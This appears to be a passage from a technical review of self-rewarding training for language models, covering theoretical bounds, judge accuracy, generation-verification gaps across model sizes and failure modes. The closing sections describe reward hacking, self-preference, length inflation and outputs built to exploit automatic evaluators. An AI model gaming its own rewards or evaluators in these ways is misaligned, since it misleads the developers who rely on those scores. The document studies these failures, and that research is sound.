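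The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the answer's length. If every token of the model's favourite answer has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token answer has a probability of $0.9^{50}$ and takes about 194 samples to find. A 100-token answer takes about 38,000, and a 500-token answer, perhaps a page of text, takes about $8 \times 10^{22}$.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this cost in the worst case if it learns about the starting model only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities. The total number of samples $m$ must satisfy

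$$m \gtrsim \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

where $C$ limits the coverage coefficient, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from, and $\gtrsim$ leaves out constant factors. The hard case is a prompt with $M$ possible answers, one of which has a probability of $2/M$ while the rest have slightly less than $1/M$. The favourite's higher probability gives it away as soon as it appears, but that takes about $M/2$ samples, and nothing in the other answers hints at which one it is.

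Huang and colleagues also prove versions of their results for answers that are nearly as likely as the model's favourite. These versions require much weaker coverage, and they may be closer to what training needs, because many different pages of text can be equally good.

### Guarantees for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The simplest sharpening method samples $N$ answers to each prompt, keeps the likeliest, and fine-tunes the model on those. The reinforcement learning version maximises the self-reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. With log-probability as the reward, the exact solution is

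$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

It raises every probability to a power and rescales them to sum to one. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, setting $\beta$ to 1 squares them and gives the first answer 47%. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 raises them to the eleventh power and gives the first answer 92%.

The table shows the main factors in the number of samples that guarantees a sharpened model, leaving out logarithms.

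| Method | Samples needed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the likeliest of $N$ answers | $C_{\text{cov}}/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ | The model can represent the result of this selection |
| DPO-style training on pairs | $C_{\text{conc}}/(\gamma^2\delta^2\epsilon^2)$ | The favourite is at least $1+\gamma$ times as likely as any other answer |
| Reinforcement learning with exploration | $\mathrm{SEC}/(\gamma^2\delta^2\epsilon^2)$ | The same margin, and limits on how unlikely an answer can be |

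Fine-tuning matches the worst-case limit except for its dependence on $\delta$ and logarithmic factors, so hardly any method can do better when only a model's coverage is known. Training on pairs needs only two answers per prompt but many more prompts. Its coefficient, $C_{\text{conc}}$, is a stricter version of coverage and is at least as large as $C_{\text{cov}}$.

With exploration, the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) replaces coverage. It measures how much trying some answers reveals about others. Exploration adds a bonus for trying answers that the current model would neglect. In a simplified class of models whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with $d$, while $C_{\text{cov}}$ can grow exponentially. Huang and colleagues call this example stylised, since anyone who knew such a model's parameters could sharpen it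 by multiplying them by a constant. Still, it shows that poor coverage need not prevent sharpening when answers share structure.

### Is the likeliest answer a good one?

These theorems concern how to reach a model's favourite answer, but they don't establish that reaching it helps. Huang and colleagues tested this with several small models on mathematics, science and logic questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and it often beat greedy decoding. Correct answers also tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

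They then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers. Compared with greedy decoding before training, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Mistral 7B gained 9% on MATH, though results varied widely between runs. The researchers chose combinations that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so typical gains are probably smaller.

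The gains from choosing among samples mostly levelled off after 10 or 20 answers, far fewer than the theory requires for finding the model's most likely answer. The experiments therefore show that some shift towards more likely answers helps, but not that the most likely answer is good. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples rose, partly because the selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning.

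Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested what happens when training pushes further. They used reinforcement learning with the starting model's log-probability as the reward, and compared it with a reward for correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 was:

| Reward | Best stopping point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 63.5% | 19.6% |
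| Log-probability, with answer length fixed in training | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct answers | 66.8% | 66.9% |

In the runs with Qwen3-4B, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell sharply, so the collapse did not come from a failure to optimise. The answers also became shorter. Each additional token can only lower an answer's total probability. A three-token guess whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of 12.5%, while a 100-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total of 0.003%. The model's most probable answer may therefore be a bare guess, even if each step of the full solution is more certain.

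Fixing the length removed most of the collapse, which supports this explanation. Mittal and colleagues conclude that choosing among a limited number of samples helps partly because it never gets close to the true maximum. Stopping training early has the same effect, but knowing when to stop usually requires some questions with known answers.

### What repeated rounds converge to

Self-rewarding methods usually run for several rounds, each starting from the model that the last one produced. He and colleagues prove what happens in the case of majority voting. If a share $p$ of a model's answers reach the most common result, one full update changes it to

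$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta$ set to 1, the majority result's share grows from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates cover only part of each step, but the share still approaches 100% under the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the majority result never changes. The model therefore ends up certain of whichever result it favoured at the start, right or wrong. The theorem treats each question separately, but training on one question can change the answers to another.

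In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues aim to explain more generally why repeated rounds of training succeed. In round $t$, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the current model's own log-probability, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. The model writes two answers to each of $n$ prompts, and a DPO-style loss trains the next model so that the difference in implied reward between the two answers matches their difference in log-probability under the current model. The next model then supplies both the answers and the rewards for the following round.

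Their central quantity is the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*$ is the favourite of the model in round $t$. For the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is exactly Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, so the figures of 194 and 38,000 apply here as well. A high condition number means that the model spreads its probability over many answers.

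Fu and colleagues first give a lower bound for a single round. On some hard problem, any method has a failure rate of at least about

$$\Pr_x\Big[\pi_1(y_1^*(x)\mid x) \le \tfrac12\Big] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

so one round cannot be relied on unless the number of pairs is large compared with the condition number. For $T$ rounds, they prove an upper bound that depends on two terms, $S$ and $F_T$:

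$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{S + F_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\sqrt c}, \qquad F_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

Here $c$ is the favourite's lowest probability across all prompts and rounds, and $\gamma$ is now the smallest log-probability gap between the favourite and the next answer. The starting model appears explicitly only in $F_T$, which shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, and that this is why self-rewarding works.

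### What more rounds add to the bound

The conclusion does not follow from the bound. Fu and colleagues define $c$ as a minimum over all rounds, including round 0. The starting model's favourite therefore has a probability of at least $c$ for every prompt, so $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)$ is never more than $1/c$. Its average, $\kappa_0$, cannot be more than $1/c$ either:

$$\kappa_0 \le \frac1c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_T \le S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S \;\le\; S + F_T \;\le\; 2S$$

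The term that fades, $F_T$, is never larger than $S$, the term that stays, so running more rounds of training improves the bound by at most a factor of two. More rounds can even worsen the bound, because taking the minimum over more rounds can lower $c$.

Fu and colleagues also state that the number of rounds needed to make the starting model's influence negligible is proportional to $\log(c\kappa_0)$. Since $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, its logarithm is never positive, so this requirement is already met before training starts.

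The bound now depends on the starting model through $c$. Because $1/\sqrt c$ is at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, the bound never falls below the single-round rate of about $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, apart from the factors involving $\gamma$ and $\delta$. Suppose every favourite is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, so $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000. With 4,000 pairs per round, roughly the number Yuan and colleagues used in their first round, and with $\gamma\delta$ and the hidden constants set to 1, the bound is about 6.1 after one round and 3.1 after infinitely many. Both values exceed 1, so they place no useful limit on a probability.

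Repeated rounds could still help. An intermediate inequality in the proof is tighter than the final theorem and might be enough to show that the condition number falls when $n$ is much larger than $\kappa_0$. But with that much data, a single round should already produce most of the improvement, so this result would not explain how iteration makes up for a weak initial model.

### Confidence in what?

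Even a tighter bound would guarantee only that the final model is confident in its most likely answer. With this reward, an exact update raises all probabilities to the same power, so it never changes which answer comes first. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right one 35% and another wrong one 25%. After three exact rounds with $\beta$ set to 1, the probabilities are about 73%, 25% and 2%. This is progress by the theorem's measure, although the model now gives the right answer less often.

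The lower bound has a related problem. Its proof concerns the probability that the new model gives to the *starting* model's favourite, as in Huang and colleagues' theorem, but the final step wrongly substitutes the new model's own favourite. With that substitution, a method that ignored its data and produced a model that always replied "I don't know" would count as having no failures. The original result about recovering the starting model's favourite is unaffected.

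Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their theory links training to performance by an outside standard only by assuming that likelier answers are better. They point out that self-rewarding experiments tend to show large early gains and then a plateau, as their theory predicts. But many learning processes slow down in this way, so the pattern is weak evidence about the cause.

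Guaranteeing that self-training improves quality requires a link between the self-reward and quality. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* assumes this link by having the model train only on outputs that a reward has verified, so its guarantee is about expected reward. A better model produces more outputs that pass the check, which gives it more training data for the next round, until the gains level off. This explains continued improvement where a reliable check exists, such as a test suite for code, but a model's judgments of its own outputs may not be reliable.

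### Judges that read the answer

OSP, SAO and Yuan and colleagues' loop all show the model the finished answer, with instructions for judging it. Like most of the methods in the earlier sections, they do not reward an answer for being likely. Fu and colleagues' theorems do not cover this kind of judging. Huang and colleagues' general definition does, since a written verdict is also a score that the model gives its own answer, but they neither prove nor test that such judging works.

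Unlike log-probability, this kind of judge can change which answer the model is most likely to give. Under a KL penalty, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the judge's score. Suppose the model writes a vague answer 80% of the time and a precise one 20% of the time, but when judging, it gives the vague answer 3 points and the precise one 4. With $\beta$ set to 0.5, training raises the precise answer's share to 65%. The model already had the knowledge to prefer the precise answer, but used it only when asked to judge.

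The model improves in this example because the precise answer is likely enough to be sampled and the judge rates it higher. Yang and colleagues give the same two conditions for confidence rewards. The model must already have a useful probability of producing good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness. For a judge that gives written verdicts, the second condition depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's answers improve when it selects among them using its own judgments.

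Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, offers a theory of why a judge with written principles might meet that condition. Young hypothesizes that pretraining on human text gives a model representations of human values that its ordinary answers do not fully express, and that a constitution brings them out when the model judges. In the mathematical version, values are directions in the model's internal representation, and whether training helps depends on which of them the constitution activates. This setup is closer to the methods people use than a log-probability reward is, but the theory assumes that a language model represents values linearly.

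## How capable the starting model must be

Zhai and colleagues do not say how proficient a model must be to do without examples of judging. Researchers can measure a model's proficiency before training starts by checking how often it writes a good answer and how reliably it tells that answer from a worse one.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the model is right with probability 0.4. If it writes two independent answers to a question, both are right with probability 0.16 and both are wrong with probability 0.36. The remaining 0.48 is the probability of a mixed pair, where one answer is right and the other is wrong. The judge can make a difference only in mixed pairs. If the judge picks the right answer in a share $a$ of them, the chosen answer is right with probability $0.16 + 0.48a$.

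| Judge accuracy on mixed pairs | Chosen answer is right | Rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37.6% | 42.4% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 67% | 48.2% | 31.8% |
| 100% | 64.0% | 16.0% |

The 45% and 67% rows correspond to TinyLlama's accuracy on helpfulness and Mistral's on summaries, both before any training as judges.

For a model that is right with probability $p$, choosing between two answers changes the share of right answers by

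$$p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

The break-even point is therefore a judge accuracy of 50%, whatever the value of $p$. The size of the gain depends on both $p$ and the judge's accuracy, and even an excellent judge helps little if the model rarely writes a right answer. With a judge that is right 67% of the time, a model that is right half the time gains 8.5 points, while one that is right 2% of the time gains 0.7.

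### Random and systematic errors

By this arithmetic, a judge with 51% accuracy should be good enough if there are plenty of pairs. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning in which the judge accepts or rejects each answer separately. If the judge accepts a share $h$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, what matters is the difference, $J = h - f$. In their mathematical model, the share of wrong answers, $q$, changes during training at the rate

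$$\dot q = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out, and a poor judge only makes this slower. If $J$ is below zero, they take over.

The two conditions are the same because when such a judge compares two answers and breaks ties at random, its accuracy on mixed pairs is $(1+J)/2$, which is above 50% exactly when $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificial errors in the rewards. The model's accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

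Random errors do little lasting harm because they cancel out. If a judge picks the right answer 60% of the time on every question, 1,000 mixed pairs contain about 600 labels that favour right answers and 400 that favour wrong ones, so training on them makes right answers more likely. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer might also be 60% accurate, because the longer answer is right on 60% of questions. On the other 40%, every label favours the wrong answer, and collecting more pairs repeats the mistake. If each question is learned separately and training continues long enough, the model trained on the first judge's labels ends up right on every question, and the model trained on the second's ends up right on 60%.

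Systematic errors can be less harmful than random ones, though. A judge that is always right on 45% of questions and always wrong on the rest would raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 45%, whereas random errors at the same rate would reduce it to zero. Any threshold for self-training therefore depends not only on the judge's accuracy but also on whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the model can learn that pattern and apply it elsewhere, as it could with a preference for longer answers.

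In practice, errors do follow patterns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines incomplete software tests used to judge a model's programs. The tests separated good programs from bad ones on average, and training did not make bad programs more common. In one run, however, close to half of the reward given because of gaps in the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated on predictable tasks.

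### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, combine the model's ability to write answers and its ability to judge them in one measure. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of an answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s(x,y)$ be the model's own score for it. Filtering or reweighting the answers by that score turns the model $\pi$ into

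$$\pi_w(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\,w\big(s(x,y)\big)$$

where $w$ converts scores into weights. A simple filter gives a weight of 1 to answers that score at least 8 out of 10 and 0 to the rest. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in average quality:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)]\Big]$$

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question, four of them right, and accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% among all ten answers to 60% among the five accepted, so the gap is 20 points. For any question that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, the filter helps exactly when the model accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones, which is again the condition that $J$ is positive.

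The relative gap divides each question's improvement by the improvement still possible. In the example, accuracy rose by 20 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap is one third. The relative gap makes it easier to compare a weak model with one that already answers most questions correctly.

The gap measures the quality of the selected answers before the model trains on them, and training can add other gains. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B on their selected answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the models also learned the required answer format. Someone who compared only accuracy before and after training would have mistaken this extra gain for good judging.

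### The gap in models of different sizes

Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K for 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each one. The models had no instruction tuning or preference training, but each prompt included four worked examples. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family when each model reasoned in writing, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 8. The last column divides the gap by the model's overall error rate, which approximates the relative gap.

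| Size | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Gap as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | 0% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 4.3% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 3.9% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 4.7% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 6.2% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 9.7% |

With this way of judging, the relative gap grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap doesn't follow this trend and stays near 2 points from 4B parameters upwards, so the relative gap grows mainly because larger models make fewer errors. Keeping the gap at 2 points is still an achievement, since the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. When Song and colleagues had models judge one another, larger judges produced a larger gap, but answers from larger models were harder to judge.

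They also conclude that the smallest models, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, cannot improve themselves. Their measurements support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The other two had positive gaps with seven of the eight judging methods and settings, of up to 4.6 points for Qwen-2 0.5B and 2.3 for Llama-2 7B.

How a model judges its answers can matter more than its size. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points when it kept the answers with the highest probability of the word "Correct", but gained 3.2 when it compared answers in a knockout tournament. For Qwen-2 1.5B, keeping only answers that passed both the probability filter and the written score gave a gap of 7.7 points, versus 3.1 for Qwen-2 72B. The larger model had less room to improve, but the result still makes it hard to name a minimum number of parameters.

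The trend with size also becomes unreliable after instruction tuning. It disappeared for the Qwen-1.5 chat and Qwen-2.5-Instruct models. It held for the Llama-2 chat models, but there were only three of them. Most self-training experiments start from instruction-tuned models, so the results for base models are at best a rough guide to those experiments.

### Tasks and rounds without a gap

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Qwen-2 models answered 7% to 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or does not, so judging its own answers adds nothing.

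In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models, two sizes from each of four families, on sentences about 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a true statement before they could produce the fact themselves. When training moved on to other subjects, they forgot how to produce the facts sooner than how to recognise them, and the larger models kept more of their ability to recognise them.

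Facts that a model has half learned might therefore be a good target for self-training, but only if the true answer appears among the model's samples. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the statements to be checked. Early in training, a model could recognise facts well above chance while almost never producing them. Both $p$ and the gain in the earlier formula are then close to zero.

A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a model to check, as with sudoku. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgments raised this to 25.8%. The 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models gained nothing from this filtering. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models' training text includes examples of people checking arithmetic but few of anyone checking a sudoku, so these models would have to work out how to do it.

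When Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B trained repeatedly on their own selected answers to GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. The answers also became less varied, and for some questions the model ended up repeatedly accepting a wrong answer. The loss of variety did not occur with correct labels.

### Gemma 3 on logic puzzles

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models of three sizes and compared the models' own labels with true ones. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. They trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

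Each model wrote eight answers per puzzle and judged every answer 16 times. An answer counted as right if the model accepted it at least 60% of the time and as wrong if the model rejected it at least 60% of the time. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its answer for up to four rounds, and a pair formed when its verdict changed from wrong to right. The table gives accuracy on all the test puzzles.

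| Model | Before | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 1B model got worse. Raising the threshold to 80% of verdicts brought it to 8.4%, but finding that setting required puzzles with known answers. With revision, the 12B model came within a point of the result from training on true labels, and that difference could be due to chance.

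That result is less impressive than it sounds, because training with true labels added only 6 points for the 12B model, compared with almost 16 for the 4B. Without revision, both models obtained about 60% of the gain that true labels gave, so the larger model's advantage came from revising its answers, not from judging them once. Qi and colleagues write that models of 12B and above can come closer to the results of training with true labels, but they trained no model larger than 12B.

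The smallest model's weakness was clearest in revision. In a sample of 100 answers, one revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong answers and turned 12 right ones wrong. The 1B model turned nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) found a related weakness in small models, which failed to identify what was missing from their reasoning even when given the correct answer.

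The 4B model was a surprisingly poor judge at the start. It accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones, so $J$ was 0.10 and its accuracy was 55%. The 1B model accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.02. With samples this small, the two judges might have been equally accurate. But the 1B model rejected two thirds of the right answers, leaving few to train on, and Qi and colleagues think this limited its improvement. After a round of training, the 4B model's accuracy as a judge reached 72% and the 1B model's reached 57%.

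A barely accurate judge, helped by repeated votes and the removal of doubtful cases, was thus enough for a gain of almost 10 points. The 4B model also improved on puzzles with six to eight people, which were harder than those in training. Its accuracy on these rose from 10.3% to 17.5%, compared with 21.4% after training on true labels. A second round of training raised accuracy to at most 20.8% with the model's own verdicts and to 30.2% with true labels.

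On ordinary mathematics, the 4B model was a much better judge but gained far less from training. It judged solutions to MATH problems with 81% to 89% accuracy, but training on 20,000 questions from a public reasoning dataset raised its MATH-500 score only from 75.8% to 77.4%. One reason may be that many of the training questions were open-ended and harder to judge. Another is that accuracy over all answers exaggerates a judge's skill when most answers are right. A model that solves three quarters of the problems could be 75% accurate by accepting every answer, but its $J$ would be zero.

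### Why some smaller models improve

Qi and colleagues point out that three other methods, R-Zero, EMPO and Intuitor, have improved models with as few as 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. None of the three uses an outside verifier to mark the answers, so a verifier cannot explain the gains. In the classification by He and colleagues, R-Zero rewards the most common result, EMPO rewards answers whose meaning agrees with the others, and Intuitor rewards confidence. These methods only need a small model to be more consistent or more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. It does not have to write a verdict or revise anything.

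How capable the starting model must be also depends on the task. He et al. trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7B and 4B parameters on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding the expression is hard, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. Each model judged its own expressions using a prompt that listed the checks, and both improved more than they did with a confidence reward. The instruction-tuned 1.7B model's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts. The base version improved with only one of them, which suggests that following the judging instructions was part of the difficulty.

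A model with fewer than 2 billion parameters can learn from its own written verdicts if the answers are easy enough to check. Gemma 1B's failure on logic puzzles is consistent with this, because checking a solution to one means following the consequences of every statement.

Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, training on its own verdicts raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 17.3% to 19.4%, a much smaller gain than the smaller Gemma 4B made. Training on true labels raised it to 30.6%. Qwen models often do well on mathematics. With majority voting as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 48.9% on a small set of competition problems, although its most common answer before training was right only about 37% of the time. But random rewards have also raised the scores of Qwen mathematics models, so good labels may not explain all of that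 gain.

Even with an outside verifier, the starting model must be capable. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 3B and 7B parameters on programs that the models had written and an outside program had graded. Both models improved and then collapsed, and training in successive periods was especially fragile with the 3B model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues let four sizes of Qwen3.5 edit their own parameters. Only the largest, with 27B parameters, improved itself, using graded answers to practice problems.

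### Earlier training and size

Larger models can also collapse sooner. When He and colleagues used majority voting as the reward, Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, and the 8B version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematics training, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3B version. The researchers suggest that larger models learn wrong labels faster. A model can choose well among its first answers and still become overconfident later, so this result is consistent with the larger relative gap that Song and colleagues found.

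Earlier training made a bigger difference than size in these experiments. Reward accuracy fell almost to zero within 200 steps for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size that had already learned from a much stronger model's written reasoning. Outside data had therefore helped make the distilled model a capable starting model.

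He et al. propose testing a starting model by how long it takes to collapse. They train it briefly with majority voting and count the steps until the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%. Seven models took between 14 and 195 steps, and those that took longer gained more from later training with correct answers. The test used less than a fifth of the computation needed for that later training. They say the test requires no correct answers, though the accuracy it tracks seems to depend on them. It also predicts how much a model gains from training on correct answers, which may differ from how much it gains from training on its own.

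For self-training on preferences, a more direct test is to measure the gap on a sample of the training prompts, separately for each kind of task, so that a good result on arithmetic does not hide a poor one on facts. Trying several ways of judging need not take much compute. Song and colleagues found that the best filter settings on GSM8K were similar across models, so a developer could look for them with a small model. But the test still needs reference answers or human judgments, even if the model never trains on them.

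## How the loop fails

A test before training shows how well a model judges the answers it gives at that point. Training then changes the answers, and often how the model judges them, so the scores can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Self-training is especially prone to this kind of reward hacking because the same model produces both the answers and the scores.

### Favouring one's own answers

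Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own text above text by other models or people, even when human readers find them equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether a model does this because it recognises its own writing. All three models they tested could identify their own text more than half the time before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made them nearly perfect at it. Self-preference increased linearly with a model's ability to recognise its own text. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated properties, to check that fine-tuning alone did not produce the effect.

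Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, proposed a numerical measure of the bias, but early measurements did not reliably separate bias from quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may always prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's and be right every time.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, got around this by using mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. For pairs in which exactly one answer was right, the researchers calculated two rates:

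$$L = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge prefers its own right answer}}{\text{pairs where the judge prefers its own answer}}$$

$$H = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge prefers its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs where its own answer is wrong}}$$

$L$ is the share of a judge's preferences for its own answers that are justified, and $H$ is how often the judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B had an $L$ of about 97% and an $H$ of 86% on MATH-500, and an $H$ of 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but generally had a higher $H$.

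Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly prefer their own answers for good reason. But a high $L$ is weak evidence of good judging. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and its opponents are right in the other 5. If it always chose its own answer without reading either one, its $L$ would be 95% and its $H$ 100%. Several of the seven opponents were small, with as few as one billion parameters, so Qwen2.5-72B started with a large advantage. That advantage may inflate the paper's correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 between solving problems well and judging well, because judges that always chose their own answers would also show a positive correlation.

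This advantage disappears in self-training, where both answers usually come from the same model. The closest thing to the judge's "own" answer is then the one it usually gives. Suppose a model makes the same mistake in seven of eight samples and gets the eighth right. If it favoured its usual answer 86% of the time, it would pick the correct answer over the mistaken one only 14% of the time, and training would make the mistake more common. Chen and colleagues compared different models' answers, so they did not measure how often this happens within one model.

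Their proposed remedy is for the judge to reason in writing before giving a verdict. This reduced $H$, and using models trained to reason at length reduced it further. Any self-judge can write out its reasoning without new data. But the models with the lowest $H$ had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so their additional improvement relied on outside data.

### Length and style

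A model that compares only its own answers can still favour features that have little to do with quality, such as length. Even a slight preference can build up over several rounds, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where answers more than doubled in length.

A simple model shows how. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is $q + \lambda n$, where $q$ is its quality, $n$ its number of words and $\lambda$ the bias per word. If lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ and are unrelated to quality, training to the optimum under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ raises the average length by

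$$\frac{\lambda s^2}{\beta}$$

If $s$ is 100 words and $\beta$ is 0.1, a bias of a tenth of a point per 100 extra words adds 100 words in one round. Three rounds add 300 if neither the bias nor the spread changes. A bias that small would be hard to notice in any single judgment.

DICE's length penalty needs no outside labels. It evens out the average length of chosen and rejected answers, which assumes that better answers are not usually longer. A length-controlled win rate corrects for length only in the evaluation, so a model can still learn to write longer answers than necessary.

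Neither method corrects for style. Headings, a confident tone or a long list of names can make an answer look better than another of the same length. Chen and colleagues mention that other researchers have reduced judges' bias towards length and position by training them on many kinds of quality assessment. Training a model that judges its own answers this way would bring back outside judging data.

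### When another language model evaluates the result

Most preference experiments use a language model to evaluate the results. This evaluator may favor the same kinds of answers as the model that judges its own answers in training, because both have learned from similar text and human ratings. A higher win rate may then mean only that the trained model gives more of the answers that both models favor.

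An evaluator can reward text that has no value. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which "null" models, which give the same output to every question, achieved top win rates on automatic benchmarks. Those outputs were designed to exploit the evaluator. Self-training leads a model to produce more of whatever the self-judge scores highly, even without such a design, and an evaluator with the same weakness would score the result as an improvement.

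Adding evaluators from other companies helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Researchers can check the trained model's answers when the correct ones are known, as in the Gemma-3-12B experiment on GSM8K. The best check for open-ended requests is a blind comparison by people.

### When agreement replaces correctness

Majority voting avoids many of these biases because it counts only final answers, regardless of how the responses are written. But a model can learn to give the same answer repeatedly without solving the problem.

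In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward, using 32 solutions to each of 16 problems per step. They ran the experiment on three sets of problems and measured average accuracy on three separate competitions.

The model's accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training, whichever set it trained on. When it trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from older AIME competitions, the peak was about as high as when training rewarded correct answers. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached by rewarding correct answers. It then collapsed, while rewarding correct answers kept producing gradual gains. Accuracy also collapsed in training on MATH, after more than two passes through the data.

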